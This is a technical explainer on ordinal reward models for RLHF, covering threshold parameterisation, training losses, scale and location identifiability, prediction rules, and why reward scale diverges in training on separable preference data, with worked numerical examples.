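# Reward scale and thresholds in ordinal reward models: what the data can identify

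## What is an ordinal reward model, and what do its thresholds do?

An ordinal reward model is a statistical model of graded human preferences. Given a prompt and two responses, it assigns each response a numerical reward and converts the difference between the rewards into probabilities for labels such as "slightly better" and "much better". Thresholds are the reward differences that separate one label from the next, and training fits them together with the rewards. Most of the difficulties with these models arise because neither the rewards nor the thresholds have a natural unit.

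Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of adjusting a language model to what people want from it. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. They then train the language model using the reward model's scores, which cost far less than new human judgements. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open chat models, the reward model is a copy of the chat model with the layer that predicts the next token replaced by one that outputs a single number. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that human preference data still matter because a program can't check whether a story is engaging, as it can check the answers to many mathematics problems without a reward model.

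### Binary and graded preferences

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which takes its name from a 1952 paper, although Ernst Zermelo had introduced it in 1929, as Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*. Write s for the reward difference, the reward of the first response minus the reward of the second for the same prompt. Then

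P(first response preferred) = σ(s), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid function σ rises from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Training minimises −log σ(reward of the preferred response − reward of the other), summed over all pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the formula: preferences are transitive, a single number per response captures them, only the difference between the two numbers matters, and judgements on different pairs are independent, with no annotator effects. Ordinal reward models usually make the same assumptions.

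Annotators often report how strongly they prefer a response, as well as which one they prefer. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the standard public example. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) asked three to five people per pair to choose among six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" (−3) to "Response 2 is much better" (3), with "slightly better" at −1 and 1. Annotators could also mark that neither response was valid. In an ordinal reward model, positive values of the level z favour the first response, so anyone who fits the model to these data has to flip the sign of the grades.

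Annotators chose from six grades, which didn't include "equally good" because the designers wanted to discourage noncommittal answers. The seventh level, 0, comes from combining their votes. For each pair, the team averaged the three most similar votes and rounded to the nearest whole number, so votes of −1, −1 and 1 become 0. About 22% of the pairs ended up at 0, and the team dropped them before training its own reward models. HelpSteer3, with 40,476 pairs, follows the same procedure. A zero in these data therefore means that annotators disagreed about which response was better, whereas the seven-point scale in Meta's human evaluation of Llama 2 had a middle option, "About the same".

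An ordinal reward model uses the grades, whereas the most common practice, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is to discard them and keep only which response was preferred.

### From one threshold to many

The model assumes that the annotator perceives the reward difference s with random error ε and judges by s + ε. In the standard version, ε follows the logistic distribution with noise scale 1, so the probability that ε falls below any value t is σ(t). If the annotator prefers the first response whenever s + ε is above zero, the probability of that preference is 1 − σ(−s), which equals σ(s). This is the Bradley-Terry model, which therefore applies one threshold, at zero, to a noisy reward difference.

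A model that allows ties needs a second threshold. In 1967 P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper argued that a judge may not perceive a small difference, and that the model should include a "threshold of sensory perception". In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) write the resulting model in terms of rewards. The first response wins with probability σ(s − α), the second wins with probability σ(−s − α), and they tie with the remaining probability. The thresholds are −α and α, and setting α = 0 gives the Bradley-Terry model. In their experiments Chen and colleagues set α to log 3, about 1.10, because two equally good responses then tie half the time.

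More grades need more thresholds. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, use 2K of them for labels from −K to K, written ζ_(−K) < … < ζ_(−1) < ζ_1 < … < ζ_K. There is no ζ_0, because level 0 occupies the whole interval between ζ_(−1) and ζ_1. A positive level k lies between ζ_k and ζ_(k+1), and a negative level −k between ζ_(−k−1) and ζ_(−k). The two outermost intervals run to infinity. To find the probability of a level, take the probability that s + ε falls below the interval's upper end and subtract the probability that it falls below the lower end:

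P(z = k) = σ(ζ_(k+1) − s) − σ(ζ_k − s) for k = 1, …, K

P(z = 0) = σ(ζ_1 − s) − σ(ζ_(−1) − s)

P(z = −k) = σ(ζ_(−k) − s) − σ(ζ_(−k−1) − s) for k = 1, …, K

This is the ordered logit. A small example with K = 2 and thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2 shows how it behaves.

| Level z | Interval | Probability | At s = 1 | At s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | below −2 | σ(−2 − s) | 0.047 | 0.100 |
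| −1 | −2 to −0.5 | σ(−0.5 − s) − σ(−2 − s) | 0.135 | 0.232 |
| 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | σ(0.5 − s) − σ(−0.5 − s) | 0.195 | 0.243 |
| +1 | 0.5 to 2 | σ(2 − s) − σ(0.5 − s) | 0.354 | 0.284 |
| +2 | above 2 | 1 − σ(2 − s) | 0.269 | 0.142 |

At s = 1, the reward difference is in the interval for +1, but that level gets only about a third of the probability, and the two levels that favour the second response together get 18%. This is because the noise is wide compared with the gaps between thresholds. If the gaps were ten times as wide and s were in the same relative position, nearly all the probability would fall on +1.

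*A latent variable model*, Soenning's teaching notes on ordinal regression, distinguishes the underlying trait from the instrument that measures it. In a reward model, the reward difference corresponds to the trait. The thresholds belong to the instrument because they depend on how many options the questionnaire has and how it words them. Rewording "better" as "clearly better" should move a threshold without changing the rewards. The HelpSteer labels complicate this reading somewhat because each is a rounded average of three votes. The average is less noisy than a single vote, and thresholds fitted to it reflect the averaging procedure as well as the annotators.

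The probability theory behind ordinal reward models is decades old. Peter McCullagh set out regression models of this kind for ordinal data in 1980, and Alan Agresti applied them to paired comparisons with graded answers in 1992. They are still used well outside language models. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) has a decision-maker express strength of preference as a number of blank cards, and treats each number as an interval between thresholds in an ordered logit. Afsharrad and colleagues present their ordinal reward model as the first principled framework for graded labels in reward modelling, but their contribution is to train the thresholds jointly with a neural reward function.

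### Two ways of fitting the model

Afsharrad and colleagues derive two losses. The first is the negative log-likelihood, −log P(z), where z is the annotator's label. In the example with s = 1, a label of +1 gives a loss of −log 0.354, or 1.04, and a label of −2 gives a loss of 3.05. Minimising the sum of this loss over all pairs is ordinary maximum likelihood for the ordered logit.

The all-threshold loss, which Jason Rennie and Nathan Srebro proposed in 2005 for ordinal labels in general, doesn't use the level probabilities. Instead, it has a separate term for each threshold that penalizes s for being on the wrong side. A threshold ζ below the label's interval contributes −log σ(s − ζ), and a threshold above it contributes −log σ(ζ − s). (The rule for choosing the sign, as printed by Afsharrad and colleagues, is off by one for positive labels. It pushes s below ζ_k for level k, while their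 probability formula puts level k above ζ_k.) For s = 1 and a label of +1, the four terms add up to 1.04, which is close to the negative log-likelihood by coincidence. For a label of −2, they add up to 6.04, about twice the negative log-likelihood, because s is on the wrong side of three thresholds and is penalized for each.

Only the negative log-likelihood comes from a probability distribution over levels. For the all-threshold loss, the five values of e^(−loss) in the example, one per label, sum to 0.75, so they are not the probabilities of the labels. Each term of that loss does have a probabilistic meaning, as the logistic loss for the yes-or-no question of whether the label lies above that threshold. After training with the all-threshold loss, a user can still put the fitted rewards and thresholds into the ordered logit formula, but they were fitted to the answers to the 2K yes-or-no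 questions and do not maximise the likelihood of the levels.

### Order and symmetry

Either loss needs thresholds in increasing order, since an ordered logit with two thresholds swapped would give some level a negative probability. Gradient descent does not enforce this order by itself. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore optimise unconstrained numbers α and compute the thresholds from them. The lowest threshold equals α_0, and each later one equals its predecessor plus the exponential of another α. An exponential is always positive, so the thresholds stay in order for any values of α. But the exponential can come very close to zero when its α is very negative, and Afsharrad and colleagues mention numerical trouble in that case. The card-based model guards against this with a fixed minimum gap between thresholds.

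The thresholds can also be made symmetric around zero, so that ζ_(−k) = −ζ_k. This takes K parameters instead of 2K. The first positive threshold is ζ_1 = exp(α_1), each later one adds another exponential to the one before it, and the negative thresholds are the positive ones with their signs reversed. The four thresholds in the example are symmetric and follow from α_1 = log 0.5 and α_2 = log 1.5.

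Afsharrad and colleagues prove that, under the ordered logit, the thresholds must be symmetric if swapping the two responses simply reverses the label probabilities. They motivate the asymmetric version by suggesting that annotators might hesitate more to endorse a response strongly than to criticise one strongly. This argument does not quite work for comparisons, because a label of +2 both endorses the first response and criticises the second, and −2 does the reverse. Asymmetric thresholds can therefore only represent an effect of position. Such an effect may exist, since annotators in HelpSteer2 preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, but Wang and colleagues could not tell whether this came from the order of presentation or from stronger models having written more of the second responses. If stronger models were the cause, the rewards should account for the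 difference and the thresholds should stay symmetric.

### Two rules for predicting a level

Many uses require a single predicted level, and there are two natural ways to get one. The interval rule picks the level whose interval contains s. The most-probable-level rule picks the level with the highest probability under the ordered logit. At s = 1, both rules give +1.

The two rules can give different predictions, although Afsharrad and colleagues describe them as equivalent. At s = 0.2, the reward difference lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the interval rule predicts 0, but the most probable level in the right-hand column of the table is +1. The second rule never predicts 0 with these thresholds. Level 0 reaches its highest probability, 0.245, at s = 0, where the levels on either side each have probability 0.258 because their intervals are wider. The most probable level changes from +1 to +2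 at s = 1.41, whereas the interval rule doesn't make that change until s = 2. The rules agree more closely as the gaps between thresholds grow relative to the noise. Multiplying rewards and thresholds by the same factor without changing the noise can therefore change the second rule's prediction, but it never changes the first's.

The accuracy of predicted levels therefore means little unless we know which rule produced the predictions. For example, a model that never predicts a tie may still give ties the right probability.

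### Strength constants set by hand

Before anyone trained thresholds inside a reward model, developers used the grades by adding hand-chosen constants to the Bradley-Terry loss. Meta's annotators for Llama 2 marked the response they chose as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure", and the developers subtracted a margin m of 3, 2, 1 or 0 accordingly. The loss became −log σ(s − m), where s is the preferred response's reward minus the other's. A "significantly better" pair with s = 1 then has a loss of 2.13 instead of 0.31. The margins raised accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%, and average accuracy from 62.5% to 62.9%. A second set of margins, one third the size, gave a similar average accuracy of 63.0%. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains from it.

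Under the ordered logit, the probability of a label at level k or higher is σ(s − ζ_k). The margin loss is therefore the negative log-probability of a label at least as strong as the one observed, with the thresholds fixed in advance at the margins. Because this loss has no upper boundary, it keeps pushing apart the two rewards of a pair labeled "slightly better" long after their difference would suit "significantly better".

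Wang and colleagues moved the constant outside the logarithm in the HelpSteer2 paper. Their scaled loss is −m log σ(s), where m is 1, 2 or 3 depending on the grade, which amounts to showing the model a "much better" pair three times. On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons with a known better response, the model trained with this loss scored 92.7, compared with 91.5 for both the plain and the margin loss. The multiplier changes how much a pair counts in training without tying its grade to a particular reward difference.

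With soft labels, the developer translates each grade into a probability p that the first response is better and minimises −p log σ(s) − (1 − p) log σ(−s). The loss for a pair is lowest when the reward difference s equals log(p / (1 − p)). Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response, which gives a difference of 1.10. They then need only assume that the labels, averaged over annotators, match the true share of the population. Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as an example of the values a developer might pick for four grades. These probabilities set target reward differences of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62, so the developer has fixed both the spacing of the grades and the overall scale of the rewards before seeing any labels.

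## When does rescaling rewards and thresholds together change nothing?

When a developer trains the thresholds instead of setting them by hand, nothing outside the model fixes the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward and every threshold by the same positive number c, the common scale factor, leaves every label probability unchanged if the spread of the noise also grows by the factor c. If the noise stays the same, the probabilities change, but the interval rule still predicts the same level for every pair.

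### With a free noise scale

The standard ordered logit adds an error ε with noise scale 1 to the reward difference s. A more general version adds qε, where the noise scale q can be any positive number. The probability that the noisy reward difference falls below the threshold ζ_k is then

σ((ζ_k − s) / q),

and the probability of a level is still the difference between two such terms. Tutz and Berger (2016), in *Separating Location and Dispersion in Ordinal Regression Models*, trace this form to McCullagh's 1980 paper, where the spread may differ from case to case. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, write it down for graded comparisons of responses and let q depend on the prompt. Here all pairs share one q.

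The formula depends on the reward s, the thresholds ζ_k and the noise scale q only through the ratio (ζ_k − s)/q. Multiplying all three by c leaves this ratio unchanged because c cancels. The example with s = 1 and thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2 shows both cases for c = 2.

| Setting | s | Thresholds | q | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | −2, −0.5, 0.5, 2 | 1 | 0.047 | 0.135 | 0.195 | 0.354 | 0.269 |
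| Rewards and thresholds doubled | 2 | −4, −1, 1, 4 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.222 | 0.612 | 0.119 |
| Noise doubled as well | 2 | −4, −1, 1, 4 | 2 | 0.047 | 0.135 | 0.195 | 0.354 | 0.269 |

The scale factor is almost the only freedom of this kind. Suppose one setting of the model has thresholds ζ_k, reward differences s and noise scale q, another has ζ′_k, s′ and q′, and both give the same label probabilities for every pair. Because σ is strictly increasing, equal probabilities require equal arguments:

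(ζ′_k − s′) / q′ = (ζ_k − s) / q for every threshold and every pair.

With c = q′/q, rearranging gives ζ′_k − cζ_k = s′ − cs. The left side doesn't depend on the pair and the right side doesn't depend on the threshold, so both equal the same constant t. The second setting is therefore the first multiplied by c and shifted by t.

*Learning Bayesian Networks from Ordinal Data* (2020) gives an example with normally distributed noise. A variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cut at −1 and 1, produces the same three categories as a variable with mean −1 and standard deviation 10, cut at −11 and 9. The second version multiplies the first variable and its thresholds by c = 10, then adds t = −1. Both versions put about 16% of cases in each outer category and 68% in the middle one.

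The problem also occurs without thresholds. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a reward model that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each response. They prove that multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number leaves every binary preference probability unchanged. Graded labels don't supply the missing unit, because the model also has to learn the thresholds, which are in the same unknown unit. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) describes a related problem with ordinal scores from several judges. In its analysis, thresholds absorb every latent location and scale, and adding more ordinal raters doesn't help because each one has its own unknown scale.

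### With the noise scale fixed at 1

Williams and Quiroz (2019), in *Ordinal Regression Models*, compare choosing a scale to choosing whether to measure income in dollars or thousands of dollars. The usual way to fix the scale is to give the noise a standard logistic distribution, which has variance π²/3, or about 3.29. This normalisation excludes no predictions, because any model with another value of q has an equivalent with q = 1.

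Once q is fixed, c must be 1, since c was the ratio of the two noise scales. The rewards and thresholds are then identifiable apart from location, meaning that the label probabilities determine them uniquely, given unlimited data and a correct model. The probabilities of all levels below ζ_k sum to p = σ(ζ_k − s), and taking the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), inverts the sigmoid to give ζ_k − s.

In the first row of the table, the running totals are 0.047, 0.182, 0.378 and 0.731, and their log-odds are −3, −1.5, −0.5 and 1. The differences between neighbouring log-odds are the threshold gaps, 1.5, 1 and 1.5. If the thresholds are symmetric around zero, this one pair also determines s and the thresholds themselves. The log-odds at the two inner thresholds, −1.5 and −0.5, average to −s, so s = 1 and the thresholds are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2.

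For a pair with s = 0.2, the four log-odds are −2.2, −0.7, 0.3 and 1.8. Each is 0.8 higher than for the first pair, so the two reward differences are 0.8 apart. The ordered logit requires this gap to be the same at all four thresholds, which is why statisticians also call it the proportional odds model. If the log-odds in real labels differed by 0.8 at one threshold and by 2 at another, the model would be wrong at any scale.

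So the first two rows of the table predict different shares of +1 judgements, 35% in the first and 61% in the second. With enough independent judgements of this one pair, a developer could tell which row was right. Doubling also changes the loss, lowering the negative log-likelihood of a +1 label from 1.04 to 0.49 and raising that of a −2 label from 3.05 to 6.00. Training can therefore reduce its loss by changing c, and on some data it can keep doing so indefinitely.

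In practice, no dataset has nearly enough labels to estimate the probabilities for a single pair. HelpSteer2 has one averaged label per pair, so the reward network has to pool information across prompts. Identifiability means that more data of the right kind would determine the scale, but the estimate from a given dataset may still be poor.

### Predicted levels

The interval rule doesn't use the noise. If s lies between ζ_k and ζ_(k+1), then cs lies between cζ_k and cζ_(k+1) for any positive c. A developer who tracks only the accuracy of levels predicted this way, or the share of pairs ranked correctly, won't see any effect from changing c, even when the predicted probabilities change a lot.

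Under the most-probable-level rule, however, rescaling can change the prediction. For example, with thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5, noise scale 1, and s = 0.1, the levels −1, 0 and +1 have probabilities 0.354, 0.244 and 0.401. The rule predicts +1 even though s lies in the middle interval. Multiplying s and the thresholds by 10 changes the probabilities to 0.002, 0.980 and 0.018, so the rule predicts 0. The prediction switches at a factor of about 1.5.

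The rules are not equivalent because the interval rule returns the median of the predicted distribution, while the most-probable-level rule returns the mode. The interval rule returns the median because the logistic distribution is symmetric around zero. If s lies above ζ_k, the levels below k have less than half the probability in total, and if s lies below ζ_(k+1), the levels up to and including k have more than half. A narrow level can contain the median and still have less probability than a wide level beside it.

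With three levels and thresholds at −a and a, the middle level's probability peaks at s = 0, where it is 2σ(a) − 1 and each outer level's is 1 − σ(a). The middle level is the most probable there only if σ(a) exceeds 2/3, which requires a to exceed log 2, or about 0.69. With thresholds at ±0.5, a model that predicts the most probable level therefore never predicts a tie. The tie threshold of log 3 that Chen and colleagues used is large enough for the model to predict ties.

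If s lies in an outermost interval, that level has more than half the probability, so the median and mode rules must both choose it. They must also both choose the level of an inner interval if s is at least log 3 (about 1.10) from both ends, because that level then has at least half the probability. Multiplying rewards and thresholds by a large c moves every s far from the thresholds relative to the noise, unless s lies exactly on one. The choice between the rules therefore matters most in a model with a small scale.

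Which rule is better depends on the measure of error. If the predicted probabilities are right, the median minimises the expected distance from the true level, and the mode maximises the chance of hitting it exactly. In the example with s = 0.1, predicting +1 instead of 0 raises the chance of being exactly right from 24% to 40%, but it also raises the average error from 0.76 to 0.95 levels. *On the Consistency of Ordinal Regression Methods* (2014) treats absolute error and exact accuracy separately when analysing which training losses lead to the best possible predictions. No single rule is best for both measures, and Afsharrad and colleagues report both.

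### The location of zero

Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the reward differences for that prompt unchanged, so comparisons within prompts cannot identify the constant. The constant can differ between prompts, so a reward of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another is no evidence that the first response is better.

Whether adding a constant to every reward matters depends on the task. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example in which it does. An agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, so it should get there quickly. Adding 2 to the reward for each step does not change preferences between stretches of behaviour of equal length, but the agent now earns 1 per step and does best by never reaching the goal. A reward model that gives one score to each complete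 response avoids this problem, because the constant raises the scores of all candidate responses to a prompt equally.

The shift t is different because it moves thresholds and reward differences together. In ordinary ordinal regression, this leaves every probability unchanged. For example, Williams and Quiroz model seal damage on space shuttle flights and obtain thresholds of 16.43 and 18.12, with the date counted in days from the start of 1960. Counting from 1980 instead would lower both thresholds by about 24 without affecting the probabilities. For comparisons, however, zero has a meaning, because s = 0 when the two responses have equal rewards.

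Symmetric thresholds rule out the shift, because if ζ_(−k) = −ζ_k, adding a nonzero t to both breaks the symmetry. With asymmetric thresholds, ruling out the shift requires suitable data, such as judgements of the same pair shown in both orders. The reward differences are then s and −s, and adding a nonzero t to each gives two numbers that are no longer opposites. Annotators have to judge each order separately. If a developer instead copies each pair, swaps the responses and reverses the sign of the label, the data are symmetric by construction and can't show whether position affected the annotators.

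Cycles of comparisons can also exclude a shift. Suppose annotators compare A with B, B with C, and C with A, in those orders. The three reward differences must add up to zero, but shifting each by t would make them add up to 3t, so t must be zero. A cycle of three excludes a shift whatever the order within each pair. A cycle of four may not, because the shifts cancel if two comparisons run forwards around the cycle and two run backwards.

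A shift remains possible if we can assign each response a number so that the first response's number is exactly 1 higher than the second's in every comparison. Adding t times that number to each reward then shifts every reward difference s by t. Such numbers exist, for example, if one language model always writes the first response and another always writes the second. A preference for the first position would then have the same effect on the labels as higher quality in the first model's responses.

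Khorasani and colleagues prove a condition of the same form for a related question, whether known margins determine an unknown noise scale. They also counted cycles in real data. After removing ties, they found no cycles among different responses in HelpSteer2, which had 6,766 comparisons for 6,765 prompts. In HelpSteer3, which had 36,299 comparisons for 22,756 prompts, only one prompt had such a cycle. Almost every prompt in HelpSteer2 has a single pair, so if every response could have its own reward, asymmetric thresholds could shift freely.

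A reward network has less freedom, because it scores both responses with the same function and isn't given their order. This helps only to the extent that position can't be inferred from the text. If stronger models wrote more of the second responses, as Wang and colleagues thought possible for HelpSteer2, the network may learn their style, and part of a position effect could end up in the rewards. Symmetric thresholds remove the ambiguity by assuming that there is no position effect, which excludes some predictions that the model could otherwise make.

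### What the identified numbers mean

With q fixed at 1, the model measures rewards in units of annotator noise. If two groups of annotators hold the same opinions and use the same boundaries between levels, but one group is twice as erratic, separate models with q = 1 would give that group rewards and thresholds half as large. So if a threshold gap is 1.5 in one dataset and 3 in another, the second dataset may have less erratic annotators, a wider level, or both. Ratios within a model are safer to compare, such as the ratio of s to the first positive threshold, which is 2 in all three rows of the table.

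An experiment by Khorasani and colleagues has the same limit. They took comparisons from HelpSteer3, set aside one annotator's judgement, and kept the cases where all the others favoured the same response. When the others' average preference strength was between 1 and 1.5, the remaining annotator agreed with their direction in 96.35% of 3,236 votes. When it was 2.5 or more, agreement was 100% in 2,065 votes. The grades therefore indicate how reliable a preference is. But stronger grades could go with larger reward differences or with less noise, and they note that their data cannot separate the two.

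The identified numbers also depend on the assumed shape of the noise. If the noise is normal instead of logistic, the ordered logit becomes an ordered probit, and the running totals from the first row of the table correspond to distances of −1.67, −0.91, −0.31 and 0.62 standard deviations. The gaps become 0.76, 0.59 and 0.93, so their proportions change too. The gaps are also no longer symmetric, so a probit with symmetric thresholds could not reproduce these probabilities. Graded labels can therefore provide some evidence about the shape of the noise. A binary label gives only one probability per pair, and either distribution can match any single probability.

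More flexible models of annotators weaken identification further. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) lets attention to the reward difference vary from pair to pair and adds a default leaning towards one response. A preference probability of 0.73, whose log-odds are 1, could come from a reward difference of 1 with full attention, a difference of 4 with a quarter of the attention, or a difference of −1 with a default of 2 in the other direction. The paper proves that, with unrestricted defaults, any set of rewards fits any set of comparison probabilities. Because all these explanations have equally high likelihood, a larger network or more labels of the same kind can't identify the scale without assumptions that rule out the alternatives.

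### Comparison with binary labels

Binary labels are enough to identify the reward difference in units of noise, without graded labels. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) shows this for a known noise scale. The sigmoid is one-to-one, so each choice probability determines one difference in total reward, and these differences determine all the totals up to an additive constant. If the noise scale q is unknown, binary probabilities determine only the ratio s/q, where s is the reward difference.

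*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that act over many steps and people who compare their trajectories, the sequences of states and actions. It shows that if people compare whole trajectories with logistic noise, their choices determine the total reward up to an additive constant. If they can also compare fragments, including an empty one with a total reward of zero, their choices determine the constant too. The empty fragment provides a fixed zero, which ordinary comparisons between responses lack.

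Without noise, people always choose the option with the higher total reward. Skalse and colleagues show that such comparisons cannot identify a positive scale factor, and in some environments they identify only the order of the rewards. Noisy comparisons are more informative because how often people choose the worse option shows how close the two options are. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data.

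Noiseless graded labels would be somewhat more informative than noiseless binary ones. For example, if A beats B by more than ζ_2, and B beats C by more than ζ_2, then A must beat C by more than 2ζ_2. But multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same positive constant c preserves every such inequality, so the labels still would not determine the scale.

An example from Knox and colleagues shows why the size of differences can matter. A safe action earns 0. A risky action earns either −10 or a prize, with equal probability. The risky action is better on average if the prize is 11 and worse if it is 9. Noiseless comparisons of the three outcomes give the same ranking in both cases, with the prize above 0 and 0 above −10. Logistic noise with q = 1 makes the cases distinguishable in principle, but no realistic dataset could measure the difference, because people would prefer 0 to the prize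 only about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11 and about once in 8,000 if it is 9.

Graded labels would help here if one of the thresholds were near the reward differences we want to distinguish. Suppose that a label of "much better" requires a noisy reward difference above 10, and that we already know this threshold from other pairs. Annotators would then call the prize much better than the safe outcome 73% of the time if it is worth 11, and 27% of the time if it is worth 9, so a few dozen independent judgements would usually distinguish the two values.

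## Why can the scale grow without limit in training?

With the noise scale fixed at 1, the true label probabilities determine the scale of the rewards. However, a training set usually has one label per pair, so the observed frequency of that label is 100%. The ordered logit gives every level a probability below 1, but when a pair's reward difference lies inside the interval for its observed label, the probability of that label approaches 1 as the common scale factor c grows. If the model can place all pairs in the right intervals at once, maximum likelihood has no finite solution.

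### Separable data

Theorem 3.1 of Afsharrad and colleagues applies when the data are separable, meaning that some setting of the model places every reward difference strictly inside the interval of its label. Multiplying the rewards and thresholds of such a setting by any c above 1 strictly lowers the loss, and the loss tends to zero as c goes to infinity. The theorem covers both the negative log-likelihood and the all-threshold loss.

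The proof needs only the fact that σ is increasing. For one pair, let u be the distance from s up to the upper end of its interval and l the distance down to the lower end. Both are positive. After multiplication by c, the probability of the label is

σ(cu) − σ(−cl).

As c grows, the first term rises towards 1 and the second falls towards 0, so the probability rises towards 1. For an outermost level, one of the distances is infinite and its term stays constant, but the other term still changes as described. Every pair's loss therefore falls. No finite setting minimises the total loss, because the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it. Each term of the all-threshold loss falls in the same way.

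The usual architecture allows this rescaling. The reward model ends in a single linear layer, so multiplying that layer's weights by c multiplies every reward difference by c. If the thresholds are symmetric and built from exponentials, adding log c to each α multiplies every threshold by c.

### Misplaced examples

If s lies outside the interval of its label, a large c makes the negative log-likelihood high. The table continues the example with s = 1 and thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and shows the negative log-likelihood for three possible labels.

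| c | Label +1 (s inside the interval) | Label 0 (s outside by 0.5) | Label −2 (s outside by 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 1.63 | 3.05 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 1.51 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 2.59 | 15.00 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 5.01 | 30.00 |

For large c, the loss of a misplaced pair grows linearly with c, and the slope is the distance from s to the nearest end of the correct interval. For the all-threshold loss, the slope is instead the sum of the distances from s to all thresholds on the wrong side, which for the label −2 is 3 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 5.

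A toy case shows how the two kinds of example balance. Let each example contribute one threshold term, −log σ(cm), where the slack m is positive if the example is on the correct side of the threshold. With ten examples of slack 1, the total loss is 10 log(1 + e^(−c)). It is 3.13 at c = 1 and 0.07 at c = 5, and it keeps falling. Now give one of the ten a slack of −1. The total becomes

9 log(1 + e^(−c)) + log(1 + e^c),

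and setting its derivative to zero gives σ(c) = 9σ(−c), so e^c = 9 and c = ln 9, or about 2.2. At this scale the model gives a probability of 0.9 to the correct side, which is the share of examples that are there.

One misplaced example therefore makes the best c finite, though possibly still large. With 99 examples of slack 1 and one of slack −1, the best c is ln 99, or about 4.6. A near miss limits c even less. If the misplaced example among the ten has a slack of −0.1 instead of −1, the best c is about 5.0. These calculations hold the arrangement of the examples fixed, but training can move the misplaced example to the correct side, which removes the limit.

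### Why separability is easy to reach

Suppose each prompt has one labelled pair and the reward function can take any value for any response. Then, for any increasing thresholds, we can fit every label by setting the second response's reward to 0 and the first response's reward to a number inside the label's interval. This works even if the annotators labelled at random, so separability is not evidence of good labels.

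Binary reward models have the same problem. L. R. Ford showed in 1957 when the Bradley-Terry model has finite estimates, and *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) states the condition in terms of teams and games. The estimates are finite if and only if we cannot split the teams into two groups where one group won every game against the other. Two responses that annotators compared only once never meet this condition.

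An infinite estimate may favour the wrong response. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) analyses a case in which one option has so few comparisons that its observed result may contradict the true rewards, and the probability of this doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. When this happens, maximum likelihood gives the worse option an infinite reward.

Extra pairs for a prompt restrict the reward differences only if the comparisons form a cycle. Suppose A is labeled better than B, B better than C, and A and C about equal, with thresholds at −a and a. The first two labels require A's reward to exceed C's by more than 2a, but the third requires the difference to be less than a, so no choice of rewards and a satisfies all three. A binary model that ignored the tie would be trained only on A above B and B above C, which is separable.

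Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, says that Ford's condition is also crucial for the Rao-Kupper model, which has a tie threshold. This example fails the condition because A never lost, yet its likelihood has a finite maximum. Ties can therefore provide information about scale that wins and losses alone do not.

The HelpSteer data contain almost no such cycles, so if each response's reward could be set independently, nearly every pair could be in its interval. A real reward network has to compute rewards from the text and gives similar texts similar rewards, so a large network may only come close to setting them independently. How close it comes depends on the network, the data and the length of training.

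### Repeated and conflicting labels

If a pair has two different labels, its reward difference can't be inside both intervals, so the data are not separable, but the estimates can still be infinite. Albert and Anderson distinguished the possible cases for logistic regression in 1984. *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Sablica, Hornik and Rusch, 2026) extends the distinction to a wide family of models that includes the ordered logit.

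Their criterion depends on how certain distances change as the thresholds and reward differences move steadily in some direction. These are the distances from s to the two ends of each observed label's interval, and a distance is negative if s is past that end. If no distance shrinks and at least one grows, the loss falls for as long as the change continues. In complete separation, which Theorem 3.1 assumes, some direction increases all the distances. In quasi-complete separation, some distances can grow while others have to stay the same. If every direction shrinks at least one distance, the data overlap. Sablica and colleagues prove that the ordered logit has a finite maximum likelihood estimate if and only if the data overlap.

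Consider a model with three levels, thresholds at −a and a, and a free reward difference s for each pair. Suppose two annotators label the same pair 0 and +1. The model does best by giving each label a probability close to one half. If s = a, label +1 has probability 0.5 and label 0 has probability 0.5 − σ(−2a), which keeps rising as a grows. The total loss falls from 1.66 at a = 1 to 1.386 at a = 5, just above its limit of 2 ln 2. The thresholds therefore diverge, although the loss doesn't tend to zero and the data are not separable.

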